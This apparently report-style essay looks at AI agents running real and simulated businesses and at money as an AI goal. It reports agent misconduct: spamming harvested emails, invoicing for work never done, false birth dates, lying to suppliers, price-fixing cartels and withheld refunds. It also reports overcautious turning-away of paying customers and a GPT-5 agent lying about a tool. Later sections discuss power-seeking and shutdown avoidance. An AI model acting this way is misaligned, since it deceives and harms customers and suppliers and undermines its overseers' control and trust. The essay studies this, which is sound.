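An earlier trial by another company shows why the first rule was sensible. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible" in 72 hours. Grok 4.5 spammed about 780 job seekers whose email addresses it had harvested from an online forum. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked them, so it switched to invoicing strangers for more than $12,000 of work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and no agent earned anything, but if a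 stranger had paid one, the payment would have looked like revenue.

The refund and delivery rules restrict another shortcut, taking money for something the customer never gets or doesn't want. The last rule requires the agent to offer something a chatbot doesn't already provide. Because outreach was banned, the businesses relied on advertising, and all twelve sales came through Google Ads.

### Who sold and who lost least

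Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* gives the number of sales and the loss for each business. These numbers, combined with the revenue figures from Faisal, also show how much each model spent.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18, $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95, $503 |
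| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130, $311 |

*Revenue and spending are totals for five businesses. Spending is revenue plus losses.*

Astra came first without selling anything. Ranked by revenue, it would have come last.

Most of Fable's revenue came from two businesses. One sold energy-code reports that builders need for permits, and took in $316 from four sales. The other sold same-day funeral programmes, and took in $338 from two sales. The funeral business had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses but also the largest loss, $503, because it spent about $420 for each $169 sale.

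Heavy advertising caused most of Fable's losses, and too few of the people who clicked went on to buy. Fable turned 1.7 per cent of clicks into purchases, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At 4 per cent, the same clicks would have produced about 26 sales and $1,640 in revenue. Even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, Fable would still have lost about $14 per business, though that result would have been enough for first place.

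Astra was cautious in several ways. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also lost some sales by applying the 24-hour rule too strictly and turning away people who were ready to pay, in one case when a Santa actor could have met the deadline.

### Why doing nothing would have won

A model that left all its money in the bank would probably have beaten all three. The accounts don't show whether businesses had to pay any fixed fees, but one of Astra's businesses, Exhibit Volume, sold nothing and lost only $18. Any fees that every business had to pay were therefore at most $18, so five idle businesses would have lost at most $18 on average, while Astra lost $89.

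The short trial causes this problem. Suppose a business spends K dollars on getting started and afterwards makes m dollars a day. Its profit after T days is

profit = m × T − K

and it breaks even after K/m days. With $200 of starting costs and $10 a day, that takes 20 days. After 77 hours, which is 3.2 days, the business is still $168 down, but after a year it is $3,450 up. A hopeless business with the same starting costs that loses another $5 a day is $216 down after 77 hours and $2,025 down after a year. The short trial ranks the good business only $48 ahead of the hopeless one, and ranks an idle business ahead of both.

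Idle and active businesses would both pay a daily fee, so adding one would not fix the ranking. Trading is worthwhile in Vending-Bench because a model has a year to earn back what it spends on stock. Luna has a similar reason to keep trading, because closing the shop would not cancel its three-year lease.

Andon Labs writes that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". That prediction was correct for this trial, since all fifteen businesses lost money, but Astra had little evidence for it. Andon Labs thought the conclusion came more from pessimism than from data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a short Chinese report.

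A rough calculation supports this. Fable made 11 sales at a rate of 1.7 per cent, which implies about 650 clicks at a cost of no more than about $2.60 each. At that price, Astra's $65 would have bought about 25 clicks for each business. A business that turned 4 per cent of clicks into sales would average one sale from 25 clicks but make none more than a third of the time, so one such failure doesn't show whether the idea was good or bad.

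Astra also acted against its own conclusion by spending $447. Spending nothing would have been better for an owner who only wanted to protect the $5,000. Fable lost more than twice as much as Astra, but it would have taught an owner more about which of five ideas might work. An agent that sensibly decides to wait can get the same score as one that fails to try.

### Costs outside the score

The published losses exclude the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not disclose. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, that cost made up most of the loss. The seven agents used about $2,800 of model time and spent $360 on other things, an average of about $400 per agent on model time and $51 on the rest. If Astra's businesses in MMM-Bench each used $400 of model time, their average loss would rise from $89 to almost $490.

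Model costs could also change the order of the three, because prices differ between models and busy agents use more text than quiet ones. Including these costs would show more accurately what the owner pays, as the café's token bills do, but it would also favor inaction even more. No agent at Bottleneck Labs earned revenue, so the one that spent the least lost the least. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of the trial, and one, Muse, slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

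The businesses also took up people's time. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other two models sent to a human. These businesses may therefore have had some help. The shop and the café had much more. People did all the physical work, caught some of the mistakes, and in Luna's case reminded the manager of its own rules.

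### Posted prices, not bargaining

Customers at these businesses seem mostly to have paid the listed price. Luna sets the shop's prices, and the café serves walk-in customers through its baristas. Fable's four energy-code reports averaged exactly $79 and its two funeral programmes exactly $169, which is consistent with fixed prices on a website. Visitors to Andon Market can talk to Luna by phone at the checkout, so they could haggle, but there is no sign that haggling has affected revenue.

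The agents had more room to negotiate with suppliers. Luna has authority over supplier contracts, and Mona opened its own wholesale accounts. The reports describe the two agents' orders, which were often unwise, but not whether they got good prices. So these trials don't show whether the hard bargaining that Liu and colleagues trained their sellers to do, or the lies that models told suppliers in Vending-Bench, would earn money in a real business.

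These cases show that a business must get many other things right before bargaining becomes useful. Holding firm on price would not have used up Mona's canned tomatoes. Fable struggled mainly to get strangers to buy at all, and a higher price would hardly have helped. In the simulations by Liu and colleagues, the buyers were already there and wanted the product.

### What three days can show

Fable showed within three days that it could get a business online and persuade strangers to pay. Four of its five businesses sold something, compared with one of Neon's and none of Astra's. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales, so its lead in selling is unlikely to be luck. Its lead over Neon in profit is much less certain, because their averages differ by only $54, while the losses of Fable's own businesses differ by as much as $408.

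A short trial can also reveal bad conduct, because a single false statement is enough. Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to give a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity". That refusal is encouraging, given that other Claude models lied in Vending-Bench. But Fable 5.2 is a different model, and an agent that expects its business to close after three days has little reason to cheat, for example by fixing prices with competitors.

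Andon Labs concludes that leading models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close. The profit figures alone don't establish either claim, because many businesses run by people also lose money in their first three days, and MMM-Bench had no human entrants for comparison. The gap between 1.7 and 4 per cent is better evidence that Fable sold less effectively than people do, although the 4 per cent comes from businesses that have usually had longer to improve their advertisements.

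The timing may have mattered too, because the trial ran just before Christmas. Fable's Santa Picked Up made four sales then, and the same idea would presumably do worse in February. The trial's 77 hours were also too short to tell whether customers would come back, or ask for refunds once they had used what they bought. The café's first month looked promising enough for somebody to call it a boom, but it wasn't clear until the autumn how few customers it would keep.

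Andon Labs could learn more by letting the same businesses run for a year, charging them for model use, and adding an idle business to the ranking. If the active businesses still finished behind the idle one, lack of time could no longer explain the result.

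## What a money objective leaves out

The agents described so far served different kinds of customers, and their goals involved money in different ways. Both differences matter when comparing what went wrong.

| Case | Who paid | Customers | Weights trained? | What was scored | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay bargainer | Nobody | Simulated from human records | Yes, on money | Payoff in dollars | Simulated people never adapted |
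| Stroller-caddy seller | Nobody | Language models | Yes, on profit | Profit | False claims about its lowest price |
| Sales pitches | Nobody | Language models | Yes, on customers' choices | Share of choices won | Slightly more misleading pitches |
| Project Vend | Office staff | People | No | Net worth | Discounts, gifts and refunds |
| Project Deal | Office staff | People, through agents | No | Prices, afterwards | Weaker agents got worse prices |
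| Vending-Bench | Nobody | Simulated | No | Bank balance | Lies, cartels and unpaid refunds |
| Shop and café | The public | People | No | No formal score | Waste and too few sales |
| Fifteen online businesses | The public | People | No | Profit after 77 hours | Inaction ranked first |

*"Weights trained" refers only to training within the experiment.*

### Too soft or too ruthless

Some of these agents earned too little because they gave money away. Others made money in ways nobody had asked for, such as inventing a supplier's quote. The main problem at the shop and the café was a lack of customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) has "No Customers" in its headline, and tougher bargaining would not have helped that store.

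Agents in the table seem soft with people and ruthless with simulations, though this may not be because the people are real. The office shop also used older models and wasn't competing on a leaderboard. Some agents don't fit the pattern either. One invoiced real strangers for work it had never done, and GPT-6 Astra topped Vending-Bench without lying to anyone.

Softness is easier to predict from the conversation. It appeared when a customer kept asking for a favour and nobody represented the owner, and it was worse when the agent couldn't see its own costs. Misconduct appeared when the agent's score included the gain but not the harm. How often agents misbehaved in those cases depended on the model and the prompt. Given identical instructions, one model paid every refund and another paid none.

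An agent can bargain too softly and also engage in misconduct. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, overpaid its suppliers and joined cartels. Telling an agent to be tougher may therefore add misconduct without fixing its soft bargaining.

### Paying only for what can be measured

Economists have studied the second failure in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Their main example was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would then neglect to encourage curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't cover.

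In the model, a worker divides attention between tasks and finds each extra hour more tiring. If one task is perfectly measurable and the other can't be measured at all, the best reward for the measured task is

reward = B₁ − d × B₂

where B₁ is what another hour on the measured task is worth to the employer, B₂ is what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth, and d is how much of the unmeasured task each extra measured hour displaces. Suppose an extra hour of selling earns a shop $30 and takes half an hour away from handling complaints, which is worth $40 an hour in goodwill. The shop should then pay a commission of $10 per hour of selling, not $30. If handling complaints is worth $60 an hour, the best commission is zero.

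Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither is worthless. The builder has no preference about how to divide the hours between tasks. Any bonus for speed, however small, then leads the builder to work only on speed, so the owner does best to pay a fixed wage. This relies on the assumption that people enjoy some amount of work and will do it without a bonus, in whatever proportions the owner asks for.

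Language models fit that assumption well, since they will run a shop when told to, without a commission. But the agent in Anthropic's office also did what its customers asked. The theory doesn't cover that case, because a fixed wage protects the unmeasured task only if the worker follows the employer's instructions.

Fast-food chains show that strong incentives are safe when the person who earns the money also owns the business. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of sales in royalties, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee who drives customers away lowers the value of their own business, whereas a manager with a large bonus could drive customers away and then leave.

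Vending-Bench scores its agent only on the final bank balance. The agent is rewarded for making money during the run but has no stake in the business afterward, so on the last day it gains nothing from keeping a customer loyal.

The theory's claim that a measured task takes attention away from other tasks carries over less easily to AI bargaining agents, since a false quote takes no more effort than a true one. But the theory also covers activities that raise the measurement without helping the employer, such as manipulating the accounts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) cites a garage that paid mechanics for each completed repair, which led them to recommend repairs that customers didn't need.

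### The terms nobody writes down

A reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each action, resembles an employment contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions will nearly always be incomplete, for the same reasons that contracts are. Their writers can't think of every situation, some outcomes are too hard to verify, and covering everything would cost too much. Even a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, for which a complete contract would have to set the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

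Contracts between people work even though they leave things out, because law and custom fill the gaps. Suppose somebody is paid for each box they carry across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks round the vase because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing the job, getting a bad name or feeling guilty. A robot whose reward counts only boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

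Adding a rule about vases doesn't solve this. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, the worker should perhaps knock the vase over, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI must be able to predict what the people around it would condemn, and must count that condemnation against an action.

In 2018, predicting what people would condemn seemed to be the hard part. Language models have since learned much, but not all, of law and custom from text, as the office shop's illegal onion contract showed. But in many of the Vending-Bench cases, the model knew the missing term. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing illegal and later proposed it anyway. It had correctly predicted the condemnation but gave it too little weight, and knowing more law would not have changed that.

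The comparison with contracts has a limit. Fines and bad references matter to human workers because they have interests outside the job. An AI agent has only the interests that its training and instructions give it, so a sanction affects its behaviour only if someone builds the sanction into its training or instructions.

### When refusing a $3 refund stops paying

The obvious way to build in a sanction is a penalty. Suppose an agent owes a customer $3 and can keep the money by ignoring the complaint. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being caught, and being caught costs P dollars, refusing earns it on average

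3 − 0.05 × P

dollars. This is positive until the penalty reaches $60, so only a penalty above $60 makes refusal a losing strategy. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, the penalty has to exceed $300, and with one chance in a thousand, $3,000. If the penalty stays at $60 while detection falls to 1 per cent, each refusal earns $2.40, and 300 of them earn $720.

The seller must also have enough money for a fine to deter it. A business with $500 can't pay a fine of $3,000. If the chance of detection is below 0.6 per cent, refusal is still profitable even if the penalty for being caught is everything the business has.

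Good records can reduce the fine needed to make refusing refunds unprofitable. Suppose the agent refuses 300 refunds in a year, each with a 1 per cent chance of being caught, and that one discovery leads an inspector to check the whole year's records. The chance of at least one discovery is 95 per cent. If the seller must then repay all $900 in refused refunds, an extra fine of about $47 is enough to cancel the expected gain. Such checks are well suited to AI sellers because their messages and payments leave a complete log.

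Before Claude Opus 4.6 withheld a $3.50 refund from a simulated customer, it weighed the time the refund would take against the "risk of bad reviews or escalation", according to Inc., but it had no figures for either. An agent told only to make money responds to a penalty if it believes the penalty exists. That may describe Opus 4.8, which Andon Labs' *Learnings from testing Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) calls "scared of getting caught".

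Penalties during training raise a different problem. GRPO, which Liu and colleagues used for their April buyer, scores each attempt against the average and spread of its group. In a hypothetical group of eight, four attempts pay the $3 and four refuse, and each refusal has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and fined $60. In 81 per cent of such groups nobody is caught, and every refusal scores +1. When one refusal is caught, it scores about −2.6, but the other three still score about +0.5.

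A bigger fine barely helps, because it also increases the spread. In a group of eight attempts, none can score below −2.65, however large the fine. On average, this training would therefore strengthen the habit of refusing, even with a fine of $1,000. Checking every refusal during training would fix this, and subtracting $4 for each one would then be enough.

An operator may not know how much an agent gains from bad conduct, or therefore how large an incentive the agent needs to behave well. Helou proposes finding out by experiment. The operator first tries different payments to learn which ones change the agent's choices, then uses them to steer the agent towards the actions with the highest total benefit. Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns, the average shortfall from the best possible total shrinks towards zero. But the payments depend on the agent's action, which the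 operator must be able to see, so a lie that looks like an honest quote would earn the same payment as an honest quote.

### Rules and separate jobs

With rules, nobody has to put a price on each offence. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat constraints as a substitute for incentive pay, to be used most where performance is hard to measure. In their account, a salesperson on commission needs few rules, while an office worker on a fixed wage needs limits on outside business during working hours.

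Rules for AI sellers are most reliable when a program enforces them. Liu and colleagues blocked their simulated April seller from accepting a price below cost, so buyers could not talk it into one. A similar program could pay every valid refund automatically, so the agent could not withhold it.

Written rules can miss behavior that does similar harm to what they forbid. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 also took part in market allocation, in which rivals divide up a market instead of fixing prices. This hurts customers in much the same way, but an instruction never to agree on prices with a competitor wouldn't forbid it. The office shop's minimum margin failed similarly when the shop began losing money through refunds instead of discounts.

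Holmstrom and Milgrom's model also implies that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the others to another, even if the two workers are identical. The first worker can then have strong incentives without neglecting the harder-to-measure tasks, because those belong to the second.

An AI business could have one agent haggle with suppliers under a profit target and another handle complaints with no target. This would remove the conflict between giving refunds and making a profit, but it wouldn't make the haggling honest. It would also work only if neither agent could overrule the other. At the office shop, the manager and the shopkeeper were assigned different jobs, but the manager usually approved whatever the shopkeeper asked for.

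### Repeat customers and reputations

Human shopkeepers pay refunds partly because they want the customer to come back. Suppose a customer brings in $1 of profit a week and would keep coming for a year. Refusing them a $3 refund loses money on average if it has more than about a 6 per cent chance of driving them away. But if an agent's final score is two weeks away, the customer is worth only $2 to it, and refusing is more profitable even if they are certain to leave. An agent scored over three days has almost no reason to care about repeat custom.

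Reputation can let new customers punish a seller too, by avoiding it because of earlier customers' reports. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested this in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. One cheat ran several of the sellers and passed off poor cars as better ones. Buyers rated each purchase, and a seller's reputation was the share of positive ratings among its last ten. When the reputation of one of the cheat's identities fell below 0.3, the cheat replaced it with a new identity that started at 0.8.

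The cheat took less than 5 per cent of all revenue with three false sellers and between 10 and 17 per cent with nine, depending on which model played the buyers. Honest sellers kept nearly perfect reputations while the false sellers' reputations fell to between 0.4 and 0.5, but the buyers didn't use this difference consistently. When the cheat ran six sellers, telling buyers to check each description against the price and the seller's reputation cut its share of revenue by roughly 30 per cent.

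Reputation was only partly effective, because sellers could start again under a new name for free. An agent that can put a business online in a day can do this more easily than a shop with a three-year lease. A deposit that sellers lose if they cheat would make a new identity expensive, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

### A score that includes more than profit

If profit leaves things out, a score could include them. Karten and colleagues propose an Economic Alignment Score, which averages four numbers between 0 and 1:

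EAS = ¼ × [(1 − b)(1 − v) + d(1 − f) + m + p]

The first term measures stability, where b is the share of firms that go bankrupt and v is how much prices fluctuate. The second measures integrity, where d is how often a buyer detects false sellers and f is how often it buys from them. The third, m, represents welfare but measures the share of firms that survive. The last, p, is profit.

The integrity figures come from the used-car market. The other figures come mainly from a second simulation, in which five firms run by language models sell the same product for a year. Each unit costs $1, each firm starts with $500, and customers buy from the cheapest firm they can see. Firms pay $2 a day and a 5 per cent tax on their cash. If the tax applies daily, as the profit formula implies, a firm that sold nothing would go bankrupt in 51 days.

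When customers compared three firms, 87 per cent of firms run by Gemini 3 Flash and 67 per cent of those run by GPT-5.4 went bankrupt after undercutting each other below cost. The survivors then charged more than three times the cost. None of the firms run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, and their price settled at about $1.94. Instructions to hold prices above cost helped when each customer saw only one firm, but when customers saw all five, more than 65 per cent of firms failed with every model, even when all five had those instructions.

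Karten and colleagues then trained Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion weights, by reinforcement learning in both markets. Customers in the price simulation followed a simple program, and the other firms and traders were frozen copies of the untrained model. In the car market, the reward was 40 per cent fraud detection, 30 per cent the buyer's gains and 30 per cent market health. The simulations became harder as the model improved, with more false sellers or fewer cooperative firms.

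The trained model raised the stability score from 0.39 to 0.62 on the mixed curriculum. Among competing firms without the stabilising instructions, 68 per cent survived, compared with none before training. In the car market, detection rose only from 88 to 92 per cent.

| Model | Economic Alignment Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained | 0.79 |
| Hermes 3 405B | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 |
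| Qwen 3.5 9B, untrained | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.38 |

The trained model came first of 20, ahead of one 45 times its size, but only it had practised in the markets that produced the score. The more useful finding is that size didn't predict the score. Hermes 4, another model with 405 billion weights, scored 0.18, less than a model with 3 billion.

A cartel would also score well on three of the four terms. If all five firms agreed to charge $2 and kept to the agreement, none would fail, prices would stay stable and profits would be healthy. The fourth term measures how well the model spots cheats as a buyer, not whether it is honest as a seller. The trained model's firms did settle near $2. With about 30 purchases a day shared among five firms, a price of $1.33 would cover stock and daily overheads, excluding the tax on cash. At $2, customers paid 67 cents more than that, and the welfare term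 doesn't penalize the firms for it.

Better terms in the score could fix that, for instance by using buyers' surplus to measure welfare. But in any sum, a high score on one term can make up for a low score on another. A model with full marks for stability, welfare and profit that fell for every fraud would score 0.75, well above Sonnet 4.6. With equal weights, a tenth of a point of integrity counts as much as a tenth of a point of profit, so a model trained on the score will learn to trade integrity for profit whenever that raises the total. An operator who doesn't want this trade can set a minimum for integrity, but that is again a hard rule.

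Karten and colleagues also divide each term by the best result among the models tested, so adding a new model can change the others' scores even if their behavior stays the same.

### The case for keeping money as the goal

These difficulties make a bank balance look attractive as a measure. A model can persuade a human judge to give it a good rating, but it can't persuade a bank to report money that never arrived. A balance also has no maximum, whereas a test with 100 questions stops being useful once models answer all of them correctly. The best balance on Vending-Bench has risen by about $822 a month, according to a line that Andon Labs fitted to the record results. And firms have pursued profit for centuries, supplying most of what people buy.

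Economic theory offers some support for this. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the theorem that, after voluntary trade in a perfect market, nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. They also discuss "selling the firm to the agent". An agent that owns the whole business loses money when it annoys its customers, so it no longer needs a separate instruction to be polite. They suggest that a program which tags photographs for a social network could be rewarded partly on advertising revenue, staff retention and bad publicity, since an offensive tag would worsen all three.

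Scoring the agent on profit over a longer period is a good way to address lost goodwill. A shop agent scored on five years of profit would have far more reason to pay a $3 refund than one scored on three days. But developers can't wait five years for each reward during training, so someone would have to estimate the long-run effects, and the agent could inflate that estimate more easily than a bank balance.

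Pursuing long-run profit doesn't solve the problem of harm to other people. An undiscovered cartel raises the owner's long-run profit, and so does a false quote that gets a supplier to cut its price. Even an agent that owned the firm would have reason to continue these practices. The theorem that competitive markets are efficient doesn't help either, because it assumes that nobody has market power and everybody has the same information. There would be nothing to haggle over in such a market, whereas an agent that earns money by bargaining gets much of it from what the other side doesn't know.

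The other advantages also have limits. A bank balance shows that money arrived, but not whether the seller earned it honestly. And if there is no maximum score, $3 counts as much at a balance of $15,000 as at $500, so an agent's incentive to avoid a refund doesn't shrink as it earns more.

### Which checks on firms reach an AI seller

People tolerate profit-seeking firms because other things restrain them, including courts, competitors and their own staff. An AI seller can escape some of these.

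An agent owns nothing, so a court can collect only from the person or firm behind it. At the San Francisco shop, that firm is Andon Labs. Liability can still work indirectly, because a firm that has to pay for its agent's lies has a reason to test the agent and restrict what it can do. The fine becomes part of the agent's own objective only if the firm includes it in the training reward or charges it to the account before the final score.

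The victim also has to notice. A customer knows when a refund hasn't come, but a supplier who lowered its price to match an invented quote may never find out. In such cases, an AI seller could be easier to hold responsible than a human one, because its records contain the price it actually paid and sometimes its written reasons for stating a different one. The records help a victim only if the firm has to keep them and hand them over.

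Employees restrain a firm when they refuse to do something wrong or report it. A language model can refuse too, and some have. But if a firm uses the same model for every job, a weakness in that model appears in every branch at once. And if two models are equally capable but one earns more because it withholds refunds, a firm that looks only at the balance will pick that one.

Competition protects customers who can compare offers. Haggling makes comparison harder, because each customer sees only their own price. The caddy seller's buyers could not see what it told the others, so none could tell when its answers differed. If sellers had to disclose that a price is personalised, buyers would know that somebody else may be paying less, but not how much less. Limiting the use of personal data would barely affect the caddy seller, because it inferred who was richest from how buyers responded to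 a price.

Bans on price agreements have a similar gap. They work well against the vending-machine cartels because the models' emails recorded the agreements. But Karten and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which simpler learning programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. If sellers' agents learn to do that, customers pay the same higher price even though there is no agreement to find.

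## Money as a goal for an AI

How well these checks work depends on why the agent is earning money. If it earns on an owner's behalf, the owner can stop it. If its goal is to fund a project of its own or to increase its balance, it has a reason to continue after the owner wants it to stop.

### Three reasons for the same sale

Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent seeks for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it seeks as a means to something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people, who want it for things like rent or holidays, but a final goal for a miser, who wants the money itself.

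An AI that sells a stroller caddy for $32.50 could have any of three reasons. It may be following an owner's instruction to make money. It may want the money as a means to something else, such as renting computers to finish a proof. Or it may value a higher balance for its own sake. The bank statement looks the same in all three cases, so an investigator has to change the agent's circumstances and see how its behavior changes.

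| Change | Agent earning for its owner | Agent using money as a means | Agent valuing money itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner tells it to stop | Stops | Has a reason to continue if its project still needs money | Has a reason to continue |
| Somebody gives it what it would have bought | Continues until told otherwise | Loses interest in earning | Continues |
| The money can never be spent | Checks whether the owner still wants it | Loses interest in earning | Continues |

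Real agents may not fit neatly into any one column. A language model can follow an instruction, please a customer and repeat a habit from training, all in one conversation. A model trained on profit also may not value profit. David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes what training rewards from what the model learns to pursue. The caddy seller may have learned only that quoting list price works well.

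An agent can still come to value something that was at first only useful for reaching a goal. A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), describes an agent that other researchers trained to open chests with keys. It came to value the keys too, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. A model trained to earn money for some purpose could likewise come to value the money itself. Thorstad thinks this is unlikely for language models, since any of them can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. But models sometimes make mistakes they can explain. Claude Fable 5, for example, proposed price-fixing that it had called illegal.

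In 2025, Andon Labs looked for signs of such motives in the agents running its seven office vending machines. An automatic daily message prompted each agent to reflect on its goals. The agents could also write notes they believed were private, which the company read. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, as a growing business would, but none collected sensitive information about customers or refused maintenance or shutdown.

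This fits agents that were earning for an owner. However, none of them made a meaningful profit, and a more capable agent with its own aims might also cooperate while it suspected people were watching. In one exchange, an agent running on GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts, and Andon Labs warned it that lying could lead to a permanent shutdown. The agent neither resisted nor admitted the lie. It offered to stop using the imaginary tool and went back to asking somebody to approve a $299 watch. It may have been protecting itself, or only trying to finish the order.

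### The argument for concern

The worry about AI and money comes from a broader argument about resources. Applied to money, it has four premises:

1. Money helps with almost any aim.
2. A capable planner seeks whatever helps with its aims.
3. An agent told to make as much as possible never has enough.
4. Money buys computing power, labour and influence, which bring in more money and make the agent harder to stop.

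Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that AI systems of many designs would tend to acquire resources and use them efficiently. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless somebody counteracts it. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "instrumental convergence" for the general idea that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same things, because those things would help with so many different final goals. His list includes resources, survival, better technology and keeping one's present goals. For example, an AI whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi could use more computers to calculate more digits.

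The third premise is that the agent's goal has no upper limit. A person who wants a house can stop saving after buying one, but an agent that wants the highest possible balance would always prefer another dollar. Bostrom argues that such an agent may keep accumulating money even if each addition is worth very little to it, as long as what it gives up to get more is worth even less.

The fourth premise is why this might matter to anyone else. An agent can buy computing power to run faster or start more copies of itself, and it can hire people to do what software cannot. It can also spend on advertising, lawyers and lobbying to change what other people allow it to do. Money can also compound. A business that starts with $500 and adds $50 a month has $3,500 after five years, while one that starts with the same amount, reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a month has about $152,000.

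Few businesses can keep that up. A vending machine serves only the people who walk past, and stocking more doesn't bring more customers. Bostrom also accepts that an agent may not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it has no easy way to do so or competes with others as capable as itself. So the fourth premise is weak for today's AI shopkeepers, which struggle to cover their costs. It is stronger for an agent that can move into any line of business and do the work more cheaply than its competitors.

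### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The second premise has drawn the most criticism. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. Something can be useful to have and still not be worth the effort and risk of getting it.

One reply is that an AI would find earning money less of a burden, since it works quickly and doesn't tire. Gallow answers that a burden is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes that the burden is small is already assuming something about the AI's desires. An AI that wants to calculate pi, for example, might not want to spend any time on invoices.

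He tests the premise by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are chosen at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. For any two actions, those desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more actions, he finds some biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. In one example with three actions, it picks the most predictable 38 per cent of the time and the least predictable 29 per cent. It also tends to choose actions that could lead to more choices later, and in many decisions it tends to keep its current desires.

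Gallow finds no general bias towards resources. Starting a business might even count as a bad choice, since it leaves a lot to chance. In a discussion of a draft, Gallow wrote that one bias favours plans for gaining power, because they open up more choices, while the other works against them, because they are less predictable. He did not know which bias would have the larger effect.

An agent that prefers to have more choices can still take large risks. In one example, an agent can end the game safely or play Russian roulette, and each time it survives, it gets the same choice again. An agent with random desires will often play, because playing can lead to more choices. A bargaining agent might stake its whole balance on one deal for the same reason, since a larger balance would give it more options.

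Thorstad objects that how far an agent will go to get money depends on what else it values. He would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He therefore separates three claims, each of which needs more support than the one before: that money or power would help many agents, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He argues that the usual arguments for catastrophe establish at most the weaker claims.

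These objections are less reassuring when an owner has told an agent to maximise its balance. Gallow's agent has random desires, so it may or may not want money, whereas an AI shopkeeper with a profit target seeks money because its owner asked it to. How far it will go is still uncertain, and Thorstad's point about other values still applies to that question. In simulation, models told to maximise a balance have lied to suppliers and withheld refunds, so their other values did not always prevent this, though keeping $3.50 from a simulated customer is far less serious than disempowering humanity.

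One of Gallow's positive results also implies that an agent whose final goal really is a bigger balance has a reason to keep that goal, because it would probably earn less if it stopped wanting money. An owner who later wants the agent to be gentler with customers may then find it harder to change, even if the agent has no interest in power.

### Counting what an agent might want

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts the first two premises in mathematical form. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and illustrates this with the saying "money is power."

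The proof works by counting the preferences an agent could have. For example, an agent with $10 might be able to buy item A today, or wait and choose between B, C and D tomorrow. It is patient, so it cares only about which item it ends up with. There are 24 ways to rank the four items. A comes first in six of them, and one of the other three comes first in the remaining 18. So even without knowing what the agent likes, we can say that waiting is the best choice for three quarters of the possible rankings.

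The general result is that if the possibilities after one action include a relabelled copy of everything possible after another, at least as many reward functions favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, which offers only one possibility. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does better by avoiding shutdown.

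The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows a policy that is optimal for its reward function.
- The two sets of possibilities match up in the way described.
- "Most" means a majority of the ways to reassign the same rewards among the states, with each way counting equally.

A shop meets few of these conditions. Its manager can't see customers' budgets, and no trained model behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limitations but expect their main conclusions to carry over. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions, as getting rich would be for Gallow. They conjecture, but do not prove, that agents will accumulate resources at other people's expense.

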